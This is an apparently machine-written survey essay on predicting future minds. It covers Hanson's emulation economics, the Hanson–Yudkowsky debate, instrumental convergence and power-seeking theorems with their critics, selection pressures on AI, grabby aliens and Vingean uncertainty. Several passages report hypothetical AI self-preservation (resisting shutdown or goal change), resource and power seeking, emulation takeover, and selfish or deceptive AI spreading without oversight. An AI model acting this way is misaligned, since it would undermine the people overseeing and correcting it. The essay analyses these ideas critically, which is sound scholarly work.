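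In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson settled on a doubling time of one month for an economy run by emulations. Caplan, reviewing the book for Econlib (2016), said he would be amazed if emulations even doubled today's growth rate. He thought hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning laws to raw materials, would get in the way. He is right that a factory that could copy itself in a few weeks would still need a site and a permit. But he offered no calculation, and some of those bottlenecks might disappear once labour was nearly free.

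Caplan had a better objection to the book's account of daily life. Hanson often argues that emulations will behave in some way because people typically do, yet he also says that employers would copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample of humanity. Caplan asked why they wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any private life, in which case most of Hanson's detail would be wrong. This objection applies only to the conclusions Hanson drew from human psychology. It doesn't weaken the wage result, and if anything supports it, since humble workaholics would accept low pay.

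The two also disagreed about whether emulations would let humans keep their property. Hanson had argued in 1994 that short people don't rise up and kill tall people, partly because they can't know which group would be next. He thought emulations would be similarly restrained if they depended on the same laws and banks as humans. Caplan replied that emulations would live through thousands of years in one human year. If each generation had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing everything, and about a hundred generations fitted into a human year, the yearly risk would be $1 - 0.995^{100}$, or about 40 percent. He didn't expect this to happen, because he thought emulations would be too docile. The arithmetic is correct, but economists have no way to find out whether the chance per generation is 0.5 percent or a thousandth of that.

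The post *Cosmic expansion vs uploads economics?* raises a different worry, that ordinary economic assumptions might no longer hold if emulations could soon surround the Sun with a Dyson sphere, because they would have so much energy. They would be rich for a while, but scarcity would return quickly unless they chose to stop multiplying. The Sun's output is about $2 \times 10^{13}$ times what humanity uses now, which is 44 doublings. If energy use doubled every 18 months, emulations would need all of it within 66 years.

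### Predicting an agent from its rationality

Writers have used rational choice theory to forecast the behaviour of artificial minds built from scratch, which, unlike emulations, may not start out human. Naudé (2022) notes in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence* that AI researchers and economists already share this theory. Both describe an agent as something that chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of a numerical score over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

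In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet a few conditions will behave *as if* it were maximising expected utility. One condition is transitivity, which means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Suppose it instead prefers C to A. If it holds A, it will pay a penny to swap it for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It then holds A again but has lost three pennies. A trader could repeat this until the agent had no money left, though a very capable agent would presumably notice what was happening.

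In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro used this theory to predict how advanced machines would behave. He imagined a robot whose only goal was to play chess well. The robot would have a reason to resist being switched off, because it couldn't win games while it was off. It would also have a reason to acquire more computing power, which would help it win, and to stop anyone changing its goal, because with a different goal it would win fewer games. Omohundro expected such tendencies in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers deliberately counteracted them.

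Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He offered three grounds for predicting what a superintelligence would do. The first is its design, on which he had already based his track hypothesis in 1998. Second, if its makers copied it from a human brain, it may inherit human motives, as Hanson's emulations do. Third, even if nobody knows its final goal, it will probably want things that are useful for almost any goal, including its own survival, better technology and more resources. This third claim is known as instrumental convergence.

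The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't establish that every rational agent will seek resources. That claim is attractive to a forecaster because she could apply it while knowing very little about the agent. But Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, pointed out in 2018 that some utility function fits anything an agent might do. A robot that only twitches is perfectly rational if it values twitching above everything else. To conclude that rational agents will seek resources, Omohundro and Bostrom also have to assume something about which goals are likely.

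Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to make that assumption precise in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). An agent might, for example, have a choice of two paths. The first leads to a single end state, such as being switched off, and the second leads to a junction from which the agent can reach any of three others. If the reward for each end state is drawn independently from the same distribution, all four are equally likely to be the best, so the second path is the better choice three times in four.

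Turner and his colleagues proved a more general result that doesn't require independent rewards. Any set of rewards can be reassigned among the states in every possible way. If one option leads to at least as many end states as another, in a suitably similar arrangement, then it is best under at least as many of these reassignments as the other. The result applies to agents that choose perfectly and care enough about the long run.

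Small changes to the toy case can also remove the bias. Suppose the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the agent loses 0.25 of reward by going to the junction, perhaps because someone tries to stop it. The second path is then best only half the time. The result also depends on how end states are counted. Even without that loss, if the first path leads to four distinguishable end states and the agent can choose among them, the second path is best only three times in seven.

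### The critics of instrumental convergence

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to work out what an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. He found that such an agent leans towards choices that leave less to chance, keep its present desires, and keep more options open for later. But he found no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He concluded that the argument gives at best weak support to the prediction that a superintelligence would bring catastrophe.

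Nathaniel Sharadin challenged an earlier step in Bostrom's argument, the idea that resources *promote* almost any goal. On one account, something promotes a goal if it makes success more probable, but this requires a baseline for comparison. If a machine wants to prove a theorem and can already do so with the computer it has, buying a second computer might raise its chance of success slightly or not at all. Sharadin examined the main philosophical accounts of promotion and argued that none of them supports Bostrom's frightening conclusion.

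Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, found "an element of truth" in the thesis that they will. But it isn't always possible to tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. A fortune is better than an army for some purposes and worse for others. This problem shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, because an agent that can have both doesn't need to compare them. Tarsney therefore thought the thesis would be most useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of near-total control.

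His conclusion seems about right, though it is awkward for forecasters because nobody has observed an agent in that position. For weaker agents, the thesis supports the modest prediction that they will tend to avoid losing options, other things equal. How often that condition holds depends on the drawbacks of keeping those options. An agent may do better to leave resources alone if the people around it can punish it for grabbing them.

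### What game theory leaves open

Economists use game theory when several agents each have to allow for what the others will do. They usually look for an equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own. There are often several equilibria. If two self-driving vehicles approach each other on a narrow road, both keeping left is an equilibrium and so is both keeping right. Superintelligence would help a driver here only by making it certain that it should do what the other one does.

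The trouble gets worse when agents meet repeatedly. Suppose two machines can each cooperate or cheat. Both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they both cheat, while a machine that cheats a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. After each round there is a probability $\delta$ that they will play again. If each would answer a single betrayal by cheating for ever, steady cooperation is worth $3/(1-\delta)$ to each of them, and a betrayal is worth $5 + \delta/(1-\delta)$. Cooperation pays whenever

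$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \delta \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

But if each expects the other to cheat every time, cheating every time is also an equilibrium, whatever $\delta$ is. When $\delta$ is high, there are also infinitely many equilibria between constant cooperation and constant cheating. A forecaster who knew both machines were perfectly rational would still not know whether they would cooperate or cheat every time.

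People often coordinate by drawing on what they have in common. In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if they had arranged neither. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and most of them would have gone at noon. Nothing in the structure of the game favors Grand Central. Their answers matched because they shared a culture, and a forecaster lacks that kind of common background with an alien mind.

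A game theorist also has to know the players' payoffs. Consider two machines deciding whether to build weapons. If each would most like to be the only one armed, both will probably arm. If each would most like neither to be armed, both may hold back, provided they trust each other. The options are the same in both cases, and only the machines' goals differ. Without some knowledge of those goals, she can list the possible outcomes but has no grounds for expecting one over another.

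Some games do have a definite answer. In a two-sided contest where one side's gain is always the other's loss, every equilibrium gives the same result. Competition among many sellers is also fairly predictable, because no single seller can affect the price and each has the same reason to undercut it. Hanson's wage result is of this type, and he notes in a footnote that it requires enough willing emulations that they can't conspire to keep their wages high. With only three or four, economists would be much less sure what to expect.

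### The Hanson–Yudkowsky dispute

In 2008 Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued at length, in blog posts, about whether ideas tested on past economies can be trusted for new kinds of mind. Hanson had looked for a pattern in earlier growth. In his IEEE Spectrum essay of that year, he estimated that the hunting population doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy every 900 years, and the industrial economy every 15. If the next era were faster by a similar factor, between 60 and 250, he expected the economy to double in somewhere from a week to a month. (Dividing 15 years by those factors actually gives three weeks to three months.)

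Yudkowsky objected that this estimate ignored what the next big innovation would be. He thought that drugs that each added five points to people's IQ might reduce the doubling time to about seven years, whereas a machine that could rewrite itself would reduce it to much less than a month. Hanson answered that he was averaging over all the innovations that might come next. That is legitimate, but anyone who knew which innovation was coming should stop using the average.

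Yudkowsky's own forecast came from a theory of why progress speeds up. Throughout history, he argued, people have improved their tools and knowledge while their brains stayed the same. A machine able to redesign its own intelligence would change that and set off the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good had described. Yudkowsky expected one such machine to pull far ahead of everything else. He refused to put numbers on how fast this would happen because small irregularities in the process would have large effects.

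Hanson tested the theory against the past. If improvements to the process of improvement matter most, the big accelerations in growth should coincide with them. But farming made growth much faster, and he found it implausible that writing, one of Yudkowsky's examples, had caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote did little to help farmers grow crops. Yudkowsky said that Hanson was reading too much into his remarks, and admitted that he hadn't thought of farming. Hanson then asked why anyone should expect such a change to cause the next acceleration if such changes hadn't caused the past ones.

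This reflected a disagreement about method. Hanson argued that every prediction leaves out some details and keeps others. One can ignore a hammer's colour when estimating how hard it is to carry, but not when judging it as a wall decoration. He thought that economists' ideas about innovation and growth were suitable for analysing the arrival of machine minds, and that decades of use by thousands of researchers had tested them. He argued that new theories are easy to invent and that "far is just the wrong place to try new things", so people should try them first on familiar things, where mistakes show up.

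Yudkowsky asked where such categories come from. One can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people, or work it out from how the poison acts on nerves and muscles, without having seen anyone drink it. He thought only the second kind of reasoning could cope with something truly new. He asked Hanson how an observer before the first humans, using only well-tested ideas, could have foreseen what human intelligence would do. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have been able to.

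Hanson's rule is a good way to choose between theories, and Yudkowsky's theory had passed very few tests. But all of economists' evidence on growth comes from a world in which human brains did the thinking and hardly changed. However many researchers have tested a theory against that evidence, they can't have tested what happens when the brain changes. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* makes a related complaint, that nobody has stated when it is permissible to extrapolate from past eras. No one would use the history of economic growth to judge whether a single bomb could kill everybody. One has to think about how bombs work to see that this history is irrelevant, and after that the extrapolation may have little to add.

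Yudkowsky himself used economic reasoning. Under the theory of comparative advantage, even a worker who is worse at everything can find a job, because the better worker gains by concentrating on what she does best. Yudkowsky accepted this but pointed out that trade has costs. A very fast machine that hired a human would have to explain the task, wait, and check the answer, which might cost more than the answer was worth. Economists would recognise this argument, and it is a serious problem for anyone who expects comparative advantage to protect human jobs.

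In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky later set out what a proper treatment would need and said that nobody had yet built a formal model of smarter agents producing smarter ones. Economists have since taken up the subject, as in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* by Tom Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026). A formal model makes the assumptions easier to criticise but doesn't supply the missing data.

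### Do existing AI systems have preferences?

All the arguments from rationality assume that an artificial mind has reasonably consistent preferences. Since about 2025 researchers have been able to test this assumption. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of several hundred. They then tried to give each outcome a single score that would account for the choices. This worked better for larger models than for smaller ones, and the larger models were less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Some of the preferences were unpleasant, such as valuing lives in some countries above lives in others.

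Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell disputed that such preferences are stable. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), which is mainly about attempts to measure models' cultural values, they found that models' answers changed a good deal with how the question was presented, and that small differences in method could change the result of a whole evaluation. A model that has to pick A or B also cannot express indifference, so a slight verbal habit can look like a preference.

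Human answers shift with wording too. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When they described the results as lives saved, 72 percent preferred the programme whose outcome was certain. When they described the same results as deaths, only 22 percent did. Economists still make useful predictions about people, chiefly in markets, where mistakes cost money and people learn from them. The instability that Khan and her colleagues found is therefore more a reason to distrust questionnaires than proof that the models have no preferences. Observing what a model does over many tasks when its choices have consequences would be more informative.

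Neither group found anything like the agents in Turner's theorem, whose goals are drawn at random. Language models learn first from a large amount of human writing, and then from further training in which a company rewards the behaviour it wants. Of Bostrom's three grounds for prediction, inheritance and design therefore seem more relevant to them than shared means, at least for now. Those two grounds give forecasters more information than the theorem does, but the training may not have produced what the company wanted, and human writing contains a very wide range of motives.

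## Natural selection as a guide to the far future

A forecaster who doesn't know what future minds will want can still ask which will leave the most copies of themselves. If minds or colonies differ from one another, pass on their traits and multiply at different rates, the traits that help them multiply will become common, even if nobody intends it. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out these three conditions in 1970, and none requires genes or living things.

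### The Price equation

Also in 1970, George Price, an American chemist who had taught himself genetics, published an equation for how selection changes a population. Let $z_i$ be the value of some trait in individual $i$, $w_i$ the number of its offspring, and $\Delta z_i$ the average difference between those offspring and their parent. A bar marks an average over the whole population. Then

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w_i, z_i)}{\bar w} + \frac{\operatorname{E}(w_i\,\Delta z_i)}{\bar w}$$

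The left side is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. The first term on the right, the covariance, measures selection, and is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to have more offspring. The second term measures how far offspring differ from their parents, whether through copying errors or because someone redesigned them.

Suppose half the colonies in some region build ships that fly at 10 percent of the speed of light, and each founds one new colony. The other half build ships that fly at 20 percent, and each founds three. The average speed is 15 percent and the average number of new colonies is 2, so the covariance is

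$$\frac{1 \times 10 + 3 \times 20}{2} - 2 \times 15 = 5$$

Dividing by 2 gives a rise of 2.5 points, so the new colonies' ships average 17.5 percent. If every new colony built ships one point slower than its parent's, the second term would be −1 and the rise would be only 1.5 points.

The equation follows from the definition of an average, so it is true of anything that leaves offspring or copies. For the same reason, forecasters can't use it to work out which traits will help colonies or machines to multiply. Most of the disputes about selection and the far future are about whether they can find that out in some other way.

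Once she knows that a trait helps, even a small advantage matters. Suppose a lineage makes up 1 percent of a population and grows 1 percent faster per generation than the rest. Its ratio to the others starts at 1 to 99 and is multiplied by 1.01 each generation. To make up 99 percent of the population it has to reach 99 to 1, which takes

$$t = \frac{\ln(99 \times 99)}{\ln 1.01} \approx 924\ \text{generations}$$

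Starting from one in a million would only double the time, to about 1,850 generations. For humans, 924 generations is about 23,000 years, but programs that copied themselves every day would need two and a half years.

The number of generations matters because a population can remain far from the outcome selection favours for a long time. Bostrom (2009) observed that humans' present reproductive instincts do not maximise how many descendants they have, and that the economist Thomas Malthus would have been surprised by the fall in birth rates in rich countries. Someone who used natural selection in 1900 to predict that richer people would have more children would have been wrong for over a century. Selection may still favour people who want large families, if that desire is heritable and conditions stay the same for long enough.

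### Colonists at the frontier

Interstellar colonisation would provide plenty of generations and be hard to control, because no order can travel faster than light. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled how selection would affect the colonists. "Seeds" land at "oases" such as stars, grow into colonies and launch more seeds. He assumed that colonists' values vary, that each colony makes its own decisions, and that whoever reaches an oasis first keeps it.

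After a long time, the colonists at the leading edge will be those whose ancestors moved fastest, because everyone else will have fallen behind. A lineage that moves 1 percent faster than its neighbours will be 100 light years ahead when the neighbours have covered 10,000. This is true whether its members hurry out of greed, religious duty or habit.

Hanson derived specific results from this. Suppose a colony launches $N$ seeds, and one in $A$ survives the journey. $N/A$ must be at least 1, or the lineage dies out. But if it were 2, a colony could launch sooner, with fewer seeds, and still leave a descendant. Some colonies would do so and pull ahead, until $N/A$ at the frontier had fallen to 1. On average, then, only one of a frontier colony's seeds founds a new colony, even if it launches a trillion.

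Frontier colonists would also spend far more on tougher seeds. If a trillion ordinary seeds are needed for one to survive, and tougher seeds face half the risk per light year, the number needed falls to its square root, a million, so colonists would spend up to a million times as much on each tougher seed.

Most of the colonised universe would eventually lie far behind the frontier. Hanson argued that colonists left there would keep much of their ancestors' impatience and try to catch up, ignoring any resource that was slow to yield a return. He compared the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. Such a wave might have passed our part of space long ago and left little for astronomers to notice.

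Hanson rightly described his assumptions about technology as weak, but his assumptions about society are much stronger. He admitted leaving out several things, including property rights and other coordination between colonies. He thought perhaps the most serious omission was the possibility that slower colonists with different values would follow the first wave. If a second wave set out from the same place at 79 percent of the speed, it would eventually fill about half the volume of the first, since $0.79^3 \approx 0.49$. Those colonists could live on the trunks, so even if Hanson is right about the frontier, most colonists might be quite unlike the ones he describes.

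*Space races*, a later analysis of fast settlement, raises a different difficulty. Hanson's colonists make many short hops, but a civilisation that could send ships directly to distant galaxies might settle everything within reach in a few generations, leaving selection little time to act. Over five generations, a lineage with a 1 percent advantage per generation would grow from 1 percent of the total to only 1.05 percent.

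### Grabby aliens

Hanson later helped to build a model of expansion that can be compared with astronomical observations. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) starts from the puzzle of why humans have appeared so early. About 95 percent of stars last longer than the Sun, some two thousand times longer. On a standard model, life must pass several "hard steps", each unlikely to happen in the time available, before it can produce a civilisation. The chance of passing $n$ hard steps within a time $t$ is proportional to $t^n$. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce a civilisation, so most civilisations should arise around long-lived stars, far in the future.

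Their explanation is that there is a deadline. "Grabby" civilisations spread at a steady speed, visibly change the regions they control, and prevent newcomers like us from arising there. Anyone who finds themselves in an empty region must therefore have appeared early, before the grabby civilisations filled it. The model has three inputs:

| Input | Evidence | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Number of hard steps, or power $n$ | Timing of events in the Earth's history | About 6, plausibly 3 to 12 |
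| Rate at which grabby civilisations appear | Today's date, treated as a typical starting date for one | Within a factor of about 2 |
| Speed of expansion | No alien regions visible in the sky | Over half the speed of light |

They estimated the first input from the model's result that $n$ hard steps and the time left over at the end each take, on average, an equal share of the available time. The Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years, of which about 1.1 billion remain. Setting $5.4/(n+1) = 1.1$ gives $n \approx 3.9$. Replacing 1.1 with the roughly 0.4 billion years that life took to appear gives 12.5.

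The third input is less obvious. If a civilisation starts a billion light years away and expands at 90 percent of the speed of light, its ships reach us about 110 million years after its first light does (ignoring the expansion of the universe). At 10 percent, the gap is nine billion years. Seeing no aliens is therefore much less surprising if they expand quickly.

From these inputs, Hanson and his colleagues estimated that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe, and that our descendants might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. Quiet civilisations would be rare too, unless very few of them ever become grabby. If there are six hard steps and each quiet civilisation lasts a million years, we should expect at least one other to be active in our galaxy now only if quiet civilisations outnumber grabby ones by more than ten million to one.

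The argument that anyone would expand in this way rests on selection. Hanson and colleagues noted that species, cultures and organisations on Earth have tended to move into empty territory when they could. They allowed that only a tiny fraction of civilisations might keep expanding, but those few would end up with most of the space. This argument is persuasive, but we can infer little else about the expanders from it.

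The inputs are much more doubtful. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, argued that there may have been no hard steps, and that humans may have appeared late in the Earth's habitable period because the planet's surface took billions of years to become suitable for complex life. They didn't claim to have refuted the older model, and *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* credits the older model with a simple explanation of why we see no other civilisations. But if Mills and his colleagues' alternative is correct, the grabby model loses its power law, and much of the puzzle it was built to solve disappears.

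It is also unclear what a colonised region would look like. Hanson's 1998 colonists rush on and leave a quiet region full of unused matter, whereas his 2021 aliens change the appearance of everything they occupy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests that machines might spread inconspicuously. Hanson and his colleagues accepted that their aliens' changes might be too subtle for us to have noticed, in which case we could not infer from the empty sky how fast aliens expand. Both of Hanson's models use selection to predict that someone will expand, but selection does not determine what the expanders leave behind.

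### What competition might remove

Competition that would lower the wages of copied minds might also change what those minds are like. *The future of human evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways this could go badly. In one, uploaded minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, because that is more efficient, until no conscious person is left. In the other, the minds stay conscious but lose things like humour, love and play, because those who spend all their time working and copying themselves crowd out the rest.

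Bostrom wanted to undermine the comfortable assumption that evolution leads towards higher and better forms of life. He did not claim that either scenario would happen, and thought we had no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that the worse paths were the default. That caution is sensible, because the outcome depends on how many resources consciousness and play use and what benefits they bring. If a mind that plays also solves problems better, selection would preserve play, but nobody yet knows whether that would be true of an uploaded mind.

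In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, made a firmer prediction about artificial intelligence. He argued that AI systems will meet all three of Lewontin's conditions: there will be many different systems, developers will base new ones on old ones or at least reuse their data and designs, and companies will copy those that perform well and drop the others.

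Hendrycks expected this process to favour "selfish" systems, meaning systems whose behaviour spreads their own kind at others' expense, whether or not they intend it. For example, a company might instruct one AI agent never to break the law and another never to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it will tend to make more money, and other companies will copy it. He concluded that the most influential AI systems would probably be selfish even if some developers built safe ones, though he allowed that unprecedented global coordination could prevent this.

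### Wolves and dogs

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024) accepted that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but replied that Hendrycks's conclusion holds only for *blind* selection, in which nobody chooses which individuals reproduce. They gave dogs as a counterexample. Breeders kept the meek and obedient animals and often killed the ones that bit people, so dogs became the opposite of selfish even though variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction were all present. People also decide which AI systems to copy, and can choose docile ones.

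Hendrycks thinks selfish systems will be copied more often, while Boudry and Friederich think they may well be copied less often. In terms of the Price equation, they disagree about the sign of the covariance between selfishness and how often a system is copied. The equation applies in either case, so Hendrycks cannot settle the disagreement by showing that natural selection occurs.

Boudry and Friederich also doubted that AI development is Darwinian enough for traits to build up as they do in animals. A deer inherits only from its parents, but AI developers borrow from rivals and sometimes replace a whole design at once. Even if selection made each generation of AI slightly more selfish, engineers might then discard the design in which the selfishness had accumulated. In the Price equation, the transmission term would then outweigh the selection term.

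Competition does not always make products more dangerous, either. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid airlines that crash and regulators punish them. Boudry and Friederich admitted that AI is harder to regulate, since it has more uses and even its designers don't fully understand how it works. Another difference is that airline passengers bear most of the risk themselves. Customers put much less pressure on a company whose product mainly harms other people.

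Boudry and Friederich's comparison with breeding has a weakness, which is apparent in a passage they quote from Charles Darwin: "Man can act only on external and visible characters". Breeders who selected dogs for flat faces also produced dogs that struggle to breathe. Hendrycks likewise noted that an AI system can spread by appearing useful as well as by being useful. Boudry and Friederich answered that natural selection would produce deceptive machines only if each generation were slightly more selfish than the last and the designers failed to notice and correct it. They knew of no compelling reason to expect that.

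Something similar has happened in rice fields. For centuries farmers pulled up barnyard grass by hand, and the plants they missed were the ones that looked most like rice. The weed came to resemble rice seedlings so closely that the two are hard to tell apart. It had no intentions, yet it survived intelligent farmers who were trying to get rid of it. The example answers Boudry and Friederich's challenge, but it also supports their main distinction, because barnyard grass sows its own seeds, whereas a dog breeder decides which dogs will mate. They agreed with Hendrycks that AI systems which "go feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision, could become a grave danger. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry called selection a proven way of producing selfish creatures and thought instrumental convergence rested on more doubtful assumptions.

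### A power that could stop the competition

A singleton could suspend selection by removing any one of Lewontin's conditions. It might limit how many copies each mind could make, so that none outgrew the others. Or it might have every colony regularly check its goals against a protected original, so that no variation arose. In *What is a singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) stressed that such a power could be good, bad or neutral, but could solve coordination problems that many independent powers might be unable to solve. In his 2004 paper he had argued that if evolution's default path was bad, only global control of this kind could avoid disaster in the long run.

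A singleton would have to act early. Once a colony is 1,000 light years away, its rulers at home must wait at least 2,000 years for a reply to any message. If colonists leave with varied goals and no safeguards, Hanson's (2008) assumptions become much more plausible. Hanson accepted that what our descendants do at such a frontier will depend on how strongly they coordinate. A forecaster can therefore use natural selection to predict only the future without a singleton, and cannot use it to determine whether a singleton will form. To predict the future with a singleton, the forecaster would need to know what the singleton wants.

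Singletons on different planets might still differ in whether they expand, and those that expanded would end up with most of the space. But civilisations that arise separately inherit nothing from one another, so this selection would happen only once. It could not build up complicated adaptations the way selection over thousands of generations can.

### Replaying the tape of life

Even where selection operates freely, it may be much easier to predict what it will favour than what form the survivors will take. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined replaying the history of life from the time of the Burgess Shale, a Canadian rock formation with fossils about 508 million years old. He thought luck had largely decided which animals of that time left descendants, and that a replay would almost certainly produce nothing like humans.

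Simon Conway Morris, a British palaeontologist whose work on the Burgess fossils Gould had used, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Life's Solution* (2003), he collected cases of convergence, in which unrelated lineages evolve the same design. Octopuses and vertebrates, for example, separately evolved similar camera-like eyes. Conway Morris argued that good solutions are few and evolve repeatedly, so something like human intelligence was close to inevitable.

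Image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, according to Mills and colleagues, while complex cells with a nucleus seem to have evolved only once. Biologists usually infer that a trait with a single origin was unlikely to evolve. But other lineages may have evolved the same trait and then died out, which is hard to determine with only one planet to study.

Richard Lenski, a biologist then at the University of California, Irvine, began a more direct test in 1988. He started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from the same ancestor and gave them identical flasks of food. Every day, his team moved 1 percent of each population to a fresh flask, where it grew back over six or seven generations. The team also froze samples every 500 generations so that it could later revive them and rerun evolution from that point.

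The twelve populations evolved alike in many ways. After 20,000 generations they grew on average about 70 percent faster than their ancestor, and all of them had larger cells. A biologist could have predicted the faster growth from the start, because the daily transfer favored faster-growing bacteria.

But the flasks also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. One of the twelve populations evolved the ability to eat it at around generation 31,500, and that population grew several times larger. The other eleven still hadn't after more than 75,000 generations.

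Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski revived frozen samples of the successful population to find out why. They reported in 2008 that none of the more than eight trillion cells of the original ancestor they tested evolved the ability, while cells from after about generation 20,000 were significantly more likely to evolve it. Some earlier mutation had apparently made the change possible, although nothing at the time showed what it would lead to. Gould had this kind of dependence on history in mind.

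Conway Morris's side can point to a later experiment as evidence that an outcome requiring rare luck in one environment can be almost routine in another. In 2016, Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich reported obtaining 46 separate citrate-using strains, some in as few as 12 generations, by leaving bacteria for long periods with little else to eat. Lenski's bacteria received fresh glucose every day, so partial steps towards using citrate brought them less benefit.

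Someone watching Lenski's flasks in 1988 could have noticed that they contained far more citrate than glucose, and that any bacterium able to eat the citrate would have an enormous advantage, even though she could not have predicted which population would evolve that ability, or when.

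## Predicting results without predicting actions

In 1988 Richard Lenski could be confident that his bacteria would grow faster over time, though he had no idea which mutations would make them do so. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people can be in a similar position with a mind more capable than their own. In 1998 he had argued that none of our usual grounds for prediction would hold once superintelligence existed. Ten years later he took a middle view, that we can often predict what such a mind will achieve without being able to predict its actions.

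In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way the car will turn at any junction, but he is confident that it will reach the airport because his friend knows the roads and wants him to catch his flight. He would be just as confident if they had set out from a different part of the city. An astronomer, by contrast, needs to know where Mars is now to predict where it will be next year.

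Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety, calls this state of mind Vingean uncertainty, after Vernor Vinge. It means being unsure what a more capable agent will do but confident of what it will achieve. Arbital's article *Vingean uncertainty* accepts that we can't work out a cleverer agent's thoughts ourselves, but rejects Vinge's conclusion that we can know nothing about minds better than ours.

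### Playing a stronger opponent

Yudkowsky plays about two games of chess a year. If he played the former world champion Garry Kasparov, he could predict only a little about Kasparov's moves. He would know that Kasparov is more likely to open with the pawn in front of his king than with the one in front of his king's knight, and that Kasparov won't allow checkmate on the next move. But he would be almost certain that Kasparov would win.

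Suppose Kasparov plays an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell their styles apart, so in any given position he would guess the same move for either of them. His belief that Kasparov is the better player affects only his forecast of who will win.

Chess players can put a number on that forecast. The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, rates players on their past results. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, a player whose rating is $d$ points above the opponent's has an expected score of

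$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A rating lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. According to *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, Stockfish is rated 3700 and the highest rating any human has reached is 2882, so Stockfish should score slightly over 0.99 against the best human player at his peak.

The formula doesn't refer to moves, so someone who doesn't know the rules of chess could use it. It is less reliable when the gap between the players is very wide. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal calculated a 1 in 24,000 chance of beating the world's top player, Magnus Carlsen, but thought the real odds would depend more on whether Carlsen was drunk.

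### The same forecast for two opponents

In *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), Yudkowsky describes a chess opponent built from his own predictions of Kasparov. In each position, he writes down the probability that Kasparov would make each legal move, and a computer picks a move at random using those probabilities. Arbital has the same example with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue in place of Kasparov, and calls the random player RandomBlue.

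Yudkowsky's forecast of RandomBlue's move is always identical to his forecast of Deep Blue's move in the same position. Yet he would expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue easily. If Deep Blue made a move to which he had given a 2 percent probability, he would assume the move was stronger than he had realized, and think his own position worse than before. If RandomBlue made the same move, he would assume it was a bad move picked at random.

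This looks like a contradiction. If someone has a probability for every move in every position, including their own replies, they can multiply these together to get the probability of a whole game:

$$P(\text{game}) = P(m_1) \times P(m_2 \mid m_1) \times P(m_3 \mid m_1, m_2) \times \cdots$$

Adding up the games that end in a win gives the probability of winning. The answer would be the same for both opponents because the numbers being added are the same.

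Suppose that on each of 40 turns, Yudkowsky assigns a total probability of 5 percent to moves that would in fact lose the game. The probability that RandomBlue avoids these moves on all 40 turns is $0.95^{40}$, or about 13 percent. Yudkowsky's figures therefore imply that Deep Blue will make a losing blunder in about 87 percent of its games, although he is sure it hardly ever will. He can't correct the figures because he doesn't know which moves are the blunders.

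Someone with unlimited computing power could follow every line of play to the end, so she would know where each move leads. Her forecast of the moves would then agree with her forecast of the result, and a player that chose moves at random according to her probabilities would blunder no more often than Deep Blue. Vingean uncertainty is therefore possible only for reasoners with limited computing power. In practice, nobody can follow every line. If there are about 35 legal moves on each of 80 turns, chess has around $10^{123}$ lines of play, more than the number of operations Seth Lloyd estimated the whole universe could have performed.

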